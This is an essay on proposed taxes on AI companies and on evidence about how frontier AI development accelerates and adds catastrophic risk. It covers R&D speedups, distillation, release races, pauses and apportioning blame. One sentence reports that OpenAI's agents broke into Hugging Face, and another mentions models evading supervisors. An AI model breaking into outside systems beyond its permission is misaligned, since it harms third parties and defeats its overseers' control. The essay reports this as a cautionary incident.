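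Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise with unemployment above that level. The unemployment measure includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the rates rise so that the program will grow if the need for jobs grows. The sponsors also hope to save some jobs directly by offsetting the tax that a company avoids when it replaces an employee with software.

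The tax would charge AI companies for harm without requiring anyone to show that a particular company's models had put people out of work. If an oil shock caused a recession, the tax would rise with unemployment even though AI had not caused the job losses. In a year of full employment, the rate would stay at its lowest even if developers were building very dangerous systems.

The act treats open-weight models differently, taxing the company that runs the model, and only if that company uses it to reduce its workforce costs. Tax officials would find that hard to judge. For example, a hospital might use a free model to answer its phones, dismiss nobody, and hire fewer receptionists the next year. Under this rule, Company A would probably owe nothing for giving its weights away. That is reasonable for a tax on lost jobs, because whoever runs the model decides whether to replace people, but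 it would be a bad way to charge for later risk, because Company A can't take the weights back.

It is also unclear whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, extend a leading economic model of automation and find that a fixed tax designed for AI that replaces workers does a lot of damage if AI makes them more productive instead. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when real wages rise. The House bill's rates also adjust, but they never fall below 2% and 3%. As a response to catastrophic risk, Choi and Connell's rule could be worse than a fixed tax, because wages might well rise while developers are racing to build dangerous systems, and the government would then be subsidizing that work.

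In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a surcharge of perhaps 10% on what AI companies charge for tokens, which he says roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. The money would go into a fund outside the ordinary budget, reserved by law for displaced workers. Weinberg wants to start collecting now, but he thinks it is too early to choose the form of support because nobody knows which industries will lose the most jobs, or when.

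Later AI disasters are at least as uncertain, so his plan would suit compensation for their victims, which nobody can pay before a disaster happens. But money for safety research can't help prevent a disaster if it is still in the fund when the disaster happens.

### Penalties that pay for safety research

Law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel want to use the tax system to make AI safer. They argue that developers spend too little on safety because they keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the gravest risks. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), they estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe.

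Eyal and Arbel's earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposed tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products, escalating tax penalties for companies that don't comply, and public safety research funded by the penalties. The published version keeps the credits but funds the research by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Eyal and Arbel think this would avoid the usual complaint that safety rules hold American companies back, because it makes safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

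Credits alone might not change much. In the earlier example, A could spend $1 million on precautions that would cut the expected harm to outsiders from $10 million to $2 million. With a 40% credit, the precautions would still cost A $600,000, and A would gain nothing by taking them, because it doesn't pay for the harm. A credit is more useful for research that A is already close to doing, such as making its model reliable enough for banks. Penalties are more promising, because A would take the precautions if skipping them meant losing $2 million in tax benefits.

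The threat of losing research credits is weaker against a company that owes no tax. Ramzanali says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They can usually save the credits for later years, so losing them would still hurt, but less than an immediate bill. The plan also depends on officials being able to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. And if every developer complied, the penalties would raise no money for the research.

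### Taxing gains and wealth

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. The bill would tax digital advertising, AI use, and the "excess profits" of AI companies so that the companies that benefit most from AI pay what Kelly calls their fair share (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The taxes would finance an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The fund would support small businesses and training for jobs that rely on human judgment, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of former wages for 26 weeks.

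The advertising tax is hard to justify as a charge for harm done by AI, but it makes sense as a charge on gains from AI, because several companies that profit from AI earn their money from advertising. The excess-profits tax would not currently apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither makes a profit.

Senator Bernie Sanders would avoid that problem by taking shares instead of cash. His bill, introduced in June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies with annual receipts of at least $200 million, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Under the text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would pay by issuing new shares. For example, a developer worth $20 billion with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. Existing shareholders would keep their shares,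 but each share would be worth $100 instead of $200. If the developer later issued a million shares to its staff, it would owe the government another million.

The bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American.

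Sanders mainly argues that AI is a public resource because companies made it from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations. Others make the argument from benefit without relying on training data. Ramzanali points to decades of government spending on the research behind AI, and ITEP, a tax policy think tank, argues that all of society has contributed to economic growth in some way.

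The idea of a tax paid in shares came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they argue that the cost would fall mainly on shareholders in successful technology companies, who are most able to pay. An income tax often misses these shareholders. For example, investors might value a developer with $1 billion in revenue and $1.5 billion in costs at $20 billion because they expect it to dominate its market. The developer would pay no income tax, $30 million under a 3% tax on revenue, and $10 billion in shares under Sanders's bill.

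Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect opponents to claim that the tax is an unconstitutional seizure of property. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they respond by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Shares in a private company may not be as interchangeable as shells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also justify the tax partly as compensation for the harms of unauthorized copying, lost jobs, discrimination by AI systems and concentrated wealth.

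The arguments from benefit and from ability to pay don't require proof that A caused any harm. Officials would need A's accounts or share price, but they wouldn't need to know whether B had used A's methods or how likely a disaster was. A couldn't excuse itself by saying that B chose freely or that Company C would have done the same work, because A would have the money in either case.

But a tax on gains, like a levy on revenue, gives developers no reason to be careful. The arguments for these taxes may also justify more than their supporters want. If AI's value comes from writing from all over the world, Brazilians and Indians should have a claim to Sanders's dividends too. And ability to pay is a reason to tax any rich company, whatever it makes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz seem to accept this, since they suggest that a 2% share tax on every listed company could quickly raise a trillion dollars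 for reparations. Anyone who thinks AI companies in particular should pay for AI disasters still has to show some connection between those companies and the risk, though it could be loose.

### Which proposals would pay to prevent a catastrophe

Most of the bills would spend the revenue on workers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes two more such proposals. Senator Ron Wyden would create an excise tax and use some of the revenue to help displaced workers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use and invest the proceeds in workers. Voters can easily imagine losing their jobs. In an August survey that Roll Call cites, 27% of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete.

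| Proposal | Main reason | Where the money would go | Could it pay to prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Harm to workers | New jobs and training | No |
| Weinberg's token tax | Harm to workers | A fund for displaced workers | No |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan | Harm from unsafe systems | Public safety research | Yes |
| Kelly's bill | Benefit | Worker programs and community benefits | Perhaps, on a generous reading |
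| Sanders's bill | Benefit | Payments to the public, health care, education and housing | Not directly, but the government's votes could help |

Roll Call quotes a passage from Kelly's bill about "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". Safety research might qualify for the money, but it would have to compete with unemployment benefits.

Sanders's bill could do more through the government's votes as a shareholder than through spending. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint representatives to each company's board. The representatives would have to promote public safety, among other goals, even when this hurt the company financially. Because the government would hold half the shares, they could press a company to delay a dangerous release.

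The commission would have more trouble slowing the whole industry. The bill forbids it to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. This rule is presumably meant to prevent price-fixing, but it might also stop the commission from making competitors slow down together. If the commission could only slow them one at a time, each company could use the familiar excuse that its rivals would carry on. A short exception for safety measures would fix this.

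The fund would also be a poor source of compensation after a catastrophe, because it would consist of AI shares.

Lawmakers may avoid addressing catastrophic risk partly because, as Faivre and Cen warn, the size of this externality is speculative. They add that even the possibility of a catastrophe has costs now, including fear and society's response. Some of those costs are easy to measure. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI evaluators, asked Congress for $73 million for its AI work in 2027.

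A tax could easily raise that much. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026. A 3% levy on that revenue would raise $1.5 billion, enough to fund the institute's request 20 times over. Congress could therefore pay for much more oversight by reserving a few percent of the revenue from any of these taxes, without estimating the chance of B's disaster.

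A tax also has a political advantage. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

### What to tax

The same 3% levy would collect very little from a developer that did not sell access to its best model. Suppose developer A had the world's most capable model, used it only for its own research, and sold $100 million a year of older products. A would pay $3 million, which is 0.2% of OpenAI's bill, even if that model was helping to build something far more dangerous. A's receipts would also be too low for Sanders's tax to apply.

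A tax on tokens would apply to A only if the law counted the tokens A used itself. Casar's office refers to the tokens companies sell, while PolicyRisk refers to the tokens their models process, with an exclusion for some research. Suppose A's researchers used $2 billion worth of tokens in a year. If the tax covered those tokens, A would owe 2% of that, or $40 million. Otherwise, it would owe only its $3 million.

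Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on token purchases mostly misses the training of new models. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* raises further problems with taxing each use, such as how to treat open-source software on a student's computer or a program that calls a model without a sale. A high tax could push people toward those uses, which are harder to monitor. The essay recommends taxing training runs instead.

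Share prices would be a better basis for charging this version of A. Investors who knew about the secret model would value A for its future earnings, so half of A's shares could be worth billions of dollars even while its sales were small. Sanders's bill would exempt A only because A's receipts would be below the bill's threshold. A threshold based on the company's value would cover A, although officials would have to estimate that value if A's shares weren't publicly traded.

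Sammet and Wale, in *Data Taxation*, worked out a tax on training that they hoped would slow progress toward AI with human-level general abilities. The fee for a model is

fee = (parameters × bytes of training data × rate) − allowance

and never falls below zero. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the allowance exempts small models. The authors illustrate the formula with no allowance, and with a rate that would charge $1 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and which they describe as trained on 45 terabytes of text. That is about 200 times what the training cost. At the same rate, a model that detects skin cancer from images would owe 73 cents, because it has only 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data.

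Anyone who trains an existing model further would pay only the difference between the new fee and the old one. If B downloaded a model like GPT-3 from A and trained it on another 4.5 terabytes, B would owe $100 million. B would thus pay only for its own training, since A would already have paid for the earlier training. But B could avoid most of the tax by distilling A's model into a much smaller one.

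James Lester objected in a forum comment that the proposed tax treats AI too much like carbon emissions. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much damage as one, so it makes sense to charge each the same rate. With AI, he argued, the first company to reach a new level of ability adds a great deal of risk, while companies that later build similar models add less, and those that build weaker ones may add hardly any.

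Suppose the first company adds an expected cost of $10 million, and nine followers add $500,000 each. The total is $14.5 million, so a uniform tax of $1.45 million per company would raise the right amount. But the first company would pay about a seventh of what it should, and each follower would pay nearly three times what it should. The first company would have little reason to hold back, even though its restraint would help most.

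Lester suggested charging for new models according to their size relative to the largest existing one. As an illustration, he would charge for any new model at least 30% as large as the current leader, in proportion to how far it exceeded that threshold. If the largest model has a size of 100, the threshold is 30, and the developer of a new model of size 150 would pay for 120 units. The threshold would then rise to 45, so a close follower releasing a model of the same size would pay for 105. The formula would therefore exempt small models, but in this example the leader would pay only about 14% more than the follower.

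A stricter version could charge only for the part of a model that goes beyond the existing frontier. In this example, the leader would pay for 50 units and the follower for none. Every developer would then prefer to let someone else go first, which would slow progress at the frontier. But developers would also have a reason to hide how capable their models were, and a follower that releases its weights to everyone could add more risk than a leader that guards its own. Lester said that his argument rested on an intuition and that he might change his mind.

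Lester also doubted that a tax was the best tool. Taxes work well on millions of drivers, whom nobody could supervise individually, but he thought that probably no more than about 20 companies could advance AI's broad abilities. With so few, he considered it more practical to require each one to get a permit from an international body before training a model beyond a certain level. That body can refuse to permit a dangerous project, whereas under a tax a rich enough company can pay and go ahead. Lester accepted that a tax has the advantage of raising revenue. The two could be combined, with a levy on sales paying the inspectors who decide on the permits.

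### Relocation, lost innovation and permission

Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies could avoid a tax by moving their data centers, training or reported profits to another country. The first country would lose the revenue and the jobs but still face the risk.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax at the point of sale, so an AI company that moved abroad would still pay on its sales to American customers. The cloud companies that run the models would help with enforcement. They would first check token counts from outside the model, then fall back on a rate based on average use, and inspect the model's internal workings only if both methods failed. Under Sanders's bill, a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if people in the United States continued to run it, or if most of its shareholders stayed the same.

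A tax on training is more closely tied to the later risk than a tax on sales, but it is easier to avoid because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. One reader of *Data Taxation* pointed out that developers could rent computers in a permissive country, while another thought that large data centers would be easier to control than carbon emissions because there are fewer of them. A country acting alone can therefore fund its inspectors with a tax on sales, but it would probably need an agreement with other countries to tax training effectively.

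A tax could also slow useful innovation. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes this objection to taxing the computing power behind AI, and adds that such a tax could make American companies less competitive. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht suggests that it might be better to subsidize computing power than to tax it, because when one company trains a model, others learn from it without paying that company.

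Albrecht is right that such benefits count, but A's methods reach B in the same way, so what others learn from A can also add to the risk. If A's release gave outsiders $3 million in benefits they didn't pay for and imposed $10 million in expected harm, the right tax would be $7 million. If the benefits were worth $12 million, A should receive a $2 million subsidy. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the two effects, and both are hard to measure.

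Irwin and colleagues propose taxing only final consumers, to protect innovation, so businesses that use AI to make something else would pay nothing. This exemption is standard advice for consumption taxes. But it would also apply when B buys A's model to speed up its research, so it would leave untaxed the sales that speed up the development of dangerous successors.

Some advocates accept that a tax would slow AI development. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect their proposed tax to reduce investment, because new investors would share their gains with the public. They also expect public representatives to delay some projects. They consider the slowdown a smaller problem than the harm AI is already doing. Someone worried about B's disaster might count the delay as a benefit if it slowed dangerous work at least as much as safety research.

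Finally, Faivre and Cen worry that a developer could see paying the tax as a moral license to continue, especially where harm is irreversible. There is some evidence that people think this way. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, several Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time.

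The parents' fine was small, and a large enough one would presumably have deterred lateness. Company managers also probably feel less guilt about their customers' distant victims than parents feel about a waiting teacher, so a tax would replace less guilt. The law can help by stating that paying the tax is no defense in court and doesn't replace safety rules. A voluntary payment would be more worrying than a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Trump and Sam Altman favored a voluntary way for the public to own shares in AI companies, and fear that companies would use such deals to buy their way out of regulation.

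Governments can also come to depend on the revenue. Under Sanders's bill, every American would have a financial interest in the success of AI companies. If a six-month pause cut the fund's value by 20%, the yearly payment would eventually fall from about $1,000 to $800, and voters might blame whoever ordered the pause. The commission would have a legal duty to put public safety ahead of the companies' profits, but Congress could change that duty if enough voters wanted the money.

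## How far present development raises later risk

Setting a tax equal to the risk that Company A adds requires an estimate of that risk, which nobody has measured. Researchers have mostly measured the pace of progress. They have data on how much AI speeds up AI research and how far other developers lag behind the leaders, and have modeled how much time a delay would gain. The evidence on competitive pressure is mostly journalism and testimony.

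### Models that help build their successors

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

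The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

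METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share held for the whole year, AI would account for about 0.7 years (eight to nine months) of the extra 0.9 years of progress.

The 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. But developers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more of it for experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than 50%. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

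pace of software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

If AI makes labor four times as productive and nothing else changes, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power for experiments, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that AI shouldn't get the credit for the second increase. This distinction matters less for A's responsibility, because A would have both built the model and bought the chips.

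A developer could report a tenfold gain in its researchers' productivity when its models were improving only twice as fast, so such gains are a poor guide to the models' progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers must become for overall progress to double. A model's abilities depend on its training computing power and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If training power keeps growing at its usual rate, the algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, and only labor increases, labor must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

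Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, adds that the speedup could compound, because better models help build better models. A naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is some evidence for the copying route, since Anthropic evidently believes rivals could use what it knows. Public data may also miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one large jump and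 otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. A tax office that relied on public releases could easily set its rate too low.

OpenAI appears to be speeding up too. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of how well its models predict text during pretraining, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

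Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves researchers. Suppose each task would take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, handing over a task saves about 41 minutes of work on average, or 11 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes after checking. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the increase in success rate could come from choosing better. If they now hand over harder tasks, the increase understates how much the agents have improved.

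These figures describe developers using their own models, but Company B might only be a customer of A's. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomized experiment, is relevant to that case. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Some worked with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and others with its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot with a single task whose goal was easy to measure, but it suggests that a developer who buys access to A's newest model can do some research much faster than with the previous one.

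Models do worse when they have to come up with the idea. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) calls the results underwhelming. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

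These failures don't contradict METR's estimate. Excellent AI assistants can double a company's pace even if they couldn't replace any of its staff. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But one invented method and two case studies are a small sample, and models released since then may do better.

### How quickly abilities spread

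Models that anybody can download are fairly close behind the leading ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Amodei similarly estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

But a six-month lag doesn't show how much the leaders' work helped the followers, who might have copied published methods, distilled the leaders' models, or made the same discoveries themselves. A's work brought the followers' models forward by one month if they would otherwise have been seven months behind, and by about a year and a half if they would have been two years behind.

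In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. In November, Reuters reported that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. These are allegations and opinions about causes. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the American models' answers and one without.

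Claims about chips raise a similar problem. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them, and since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licenses for many of these arrangements. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. This is a forecast from a company with an interest in keeping the chips. If it is accurate, Moonshot's progress depends heavily on something American officials can restrict, so A can't assume that a Chinese company would soon do the same work. The forecast isn't evidence that Moonshot depends on A's research, though, because a company could need foreign chips and still invent all its own methods.

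### Whether one release hurries another

ChatGPT is the best-known case of a product that changed competitors' plans. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but hadn't opened it to the general public. Within a month of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red", according to The New York Times. In January 2023, the newspaper reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of whether new AI products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March.

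That April, Bloomberg reported that a Google manager had overruled her own team's risk evaluation, which found that Bard wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had decided a limited experimental launch was appropriate. This is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT affected Google's schedule, but weaker evidence that it made Google less careful, because Google might have overruled a cautious reviewer even without ChatGPT.

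Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This may have delayed the race among chatbots by some months, but only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Rivals have continued to affect each other's release schedules. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models for serious risks, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and shorter testing wouldn't matter much if the tests were as thorough.

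*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI workers that eventually had 1,386 signatories, also says every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories know the industry well, but they were arguing for government help, and the statement doesn't estimate how many weeks of testing companies have given up because of competition.

Companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter monitoring and security after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. An incident can make a developer more cautious even while its rivals push it to move faster. Nobody has worked out how a release affects competitors' precautions on average, and it would be hard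 to do because companies hear about each other's products and about new dangers at the same time.

### What one developer's delay achieves

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is a test of how much one company's restraint matters. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think this figure is slightly too low.

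The estimate is so small partly because it assumes that research continues while the training run is delayed. Anthropic's staff can still improve algorithms, run experiments and use their existing models, so when the run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of discoveries. The delay therefore hardly slows the research behind later runs.

Restricting research has a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence.

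| Restraint | What it postpones | Median or modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
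| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The waits add up because they apply to one model after another. Progress continues during them because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Both sets of estimates also rely on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that model of progress.

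The estimate of two to three days is weaker support than it appears for A's excuse that its restraint makes no difference. That excuse depends on another company doing A's work, but the delay achieves so little largely because A keeps doing most of the work itself. A company that stopped its research, or stopped publishing and selling anything that helped others, would have a different effect, which the estimate doesn't cover.

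The figure also weakens the case for A to slow down. A company that gives up six weeks of its lead gains only about two and a half days, which is a poor return if time is all it wanted. Suppose that B's disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. At an interest rate of 5% a year, postponing that loss by two and a half days is worth about $34,000.

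The six-week delay is much more worthwhile if the company uses it to make a disaster less likely, as Anthropic intends. Reducing the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100 would be worth about $9 million. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the delay, because it affects the company's work afterward.

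### From faster progress to greater danger

Speeding up AI development doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, even though METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

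Researchers often express progress as growth in effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. With tenfold growth, the newer model is far more capable, but it could be safer or more dangerous than the older one.

Inferring greater danger from faster progress requires two assumptions. The first is that test scores track the abilities that could cause a disaster. Anthropic's index mostly covers well-specified tasks, and a model might improve quickly at those without getting much better at, say, evading its supervisors. The second is that precautions fail to keep up. Amodei makes this assumption in arguing for slowing capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*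 (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki made a similar connection in September, when he described how faster progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

A simple model shows how much depends on the second assumption. Suppose that, at the old pace, developers would need six years to build a system as dangerous as B's, and people would need six years to prepare for it. If both go twice as fast, both take three years and people are ready when the system arrives. If development goes twice as fast but preparation goes only 1.5 times as fast, preparation takes four years, so the system exists for a year before people are ready. If each such year carries a 2% chance of disaster, the faster progress adds 2 percentage points of risk.

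Now suppose that without A, developers would have gone 1.8 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. The dangerous system would have arrived after three years and four months, leaving an unprotected period of eight months instead of a year. A has therefore lengthened the unprotected period by four months and raised the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

However, that assumes A did nothing for safety. If preparation would have gone only 1.3 times as fast without A's safety research, it would have taken about four years and seven months. The unprotected period would then have lasted about 15 months without A, compared with 12 months with it, so A has reduced the risk by about half a percentage point. A reduces the risk if preparation without it would have gone less than about 1.38 times as fast. Nobody can estimate that pace accurately enough to know whether A has raised or reduced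 the risk.

The 2% is also a guess. It depends on whether anyone deploys the system carelessly, whether criminals can get hold of it, and how quickly governments respond. None of the studies of research speed measured these things.

Present work other than safety research can also reduce later risk. The models that speed up AI research can help people study alignment and find weaknesses in software before criminals do. Weaker systems can cause near misses that lead companies to take more care, as the Hugging Face intrusion did at OpenAI. If developers had released nothing until their systems were much stronger, the first accident might have been much worse. Opponents of pauses add that chips would keep accumulating during one, so progress afterward might come in a larger, less predictable jump.

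These benefits are as hard to measure as the harms, and some of them exist only because of the danger. A deserves credit for helping a hospital repair its software, but less if criminals were exploiting the flaw with a copy of A's own model. Near misses help only if developers learn from them. A company that patched one failure and went back to its old schedule would gain little protection against a different one.

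The most useful missing measurement is how much safety work is speeding up compared with everything else. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that developers spend little on safety, but a small budget can still grow quickly. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

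## Dividing the cost among many contributors

Even if researchers could measure the total risk that frontier development adds, someone would still have to divide it among the developers. Suppose A, B and C each publish a method for making models more capable, and anyone who combines any two of these methods can build a dangerous system. After the builder pays what it can, $90 million of expected harm remains uncovered.

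### What would have happened without one developer

Under the but-for test, a party is responsible for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Without A, the methods of B and C would still be enough and the expected harm would still be $90 million, so A owes nothing. The same is true of B and C, so nobody pays, even though there would be no danger if all three had kept their methods to themselves.

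Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a case with the same structure. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain, and the force of any two is enough to send it over the edge. Under the but-for test, none of them destroyed the car.

Now suppose that A's method is essential but works only in combination with B's or C's. Without A there would be no harm, so A owes the full $90 million, even though its method is harmless by itself. Without B, the methods of A and C would still be enough to cause the harm, so B owes nothing, and neither does C.

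The test can also result in developers owing too much in total. If the danger required exactly two methods, A's and B's, each developer would owe $90 million, for a total of $180 million. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) collects other examples in which this way of measuring impact gives wrong results when several people are involved.

Still, the but-for test is the right one for a developer choosing what to do after the others have decided. If any two of the three methods are enough to cause the harm, and B and C have already published theirs, A would not prevent the harm by withholding its own. This is a numerical version of the replaceability excuse, to which Parfit replies that the three did the harm together.

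### Market share

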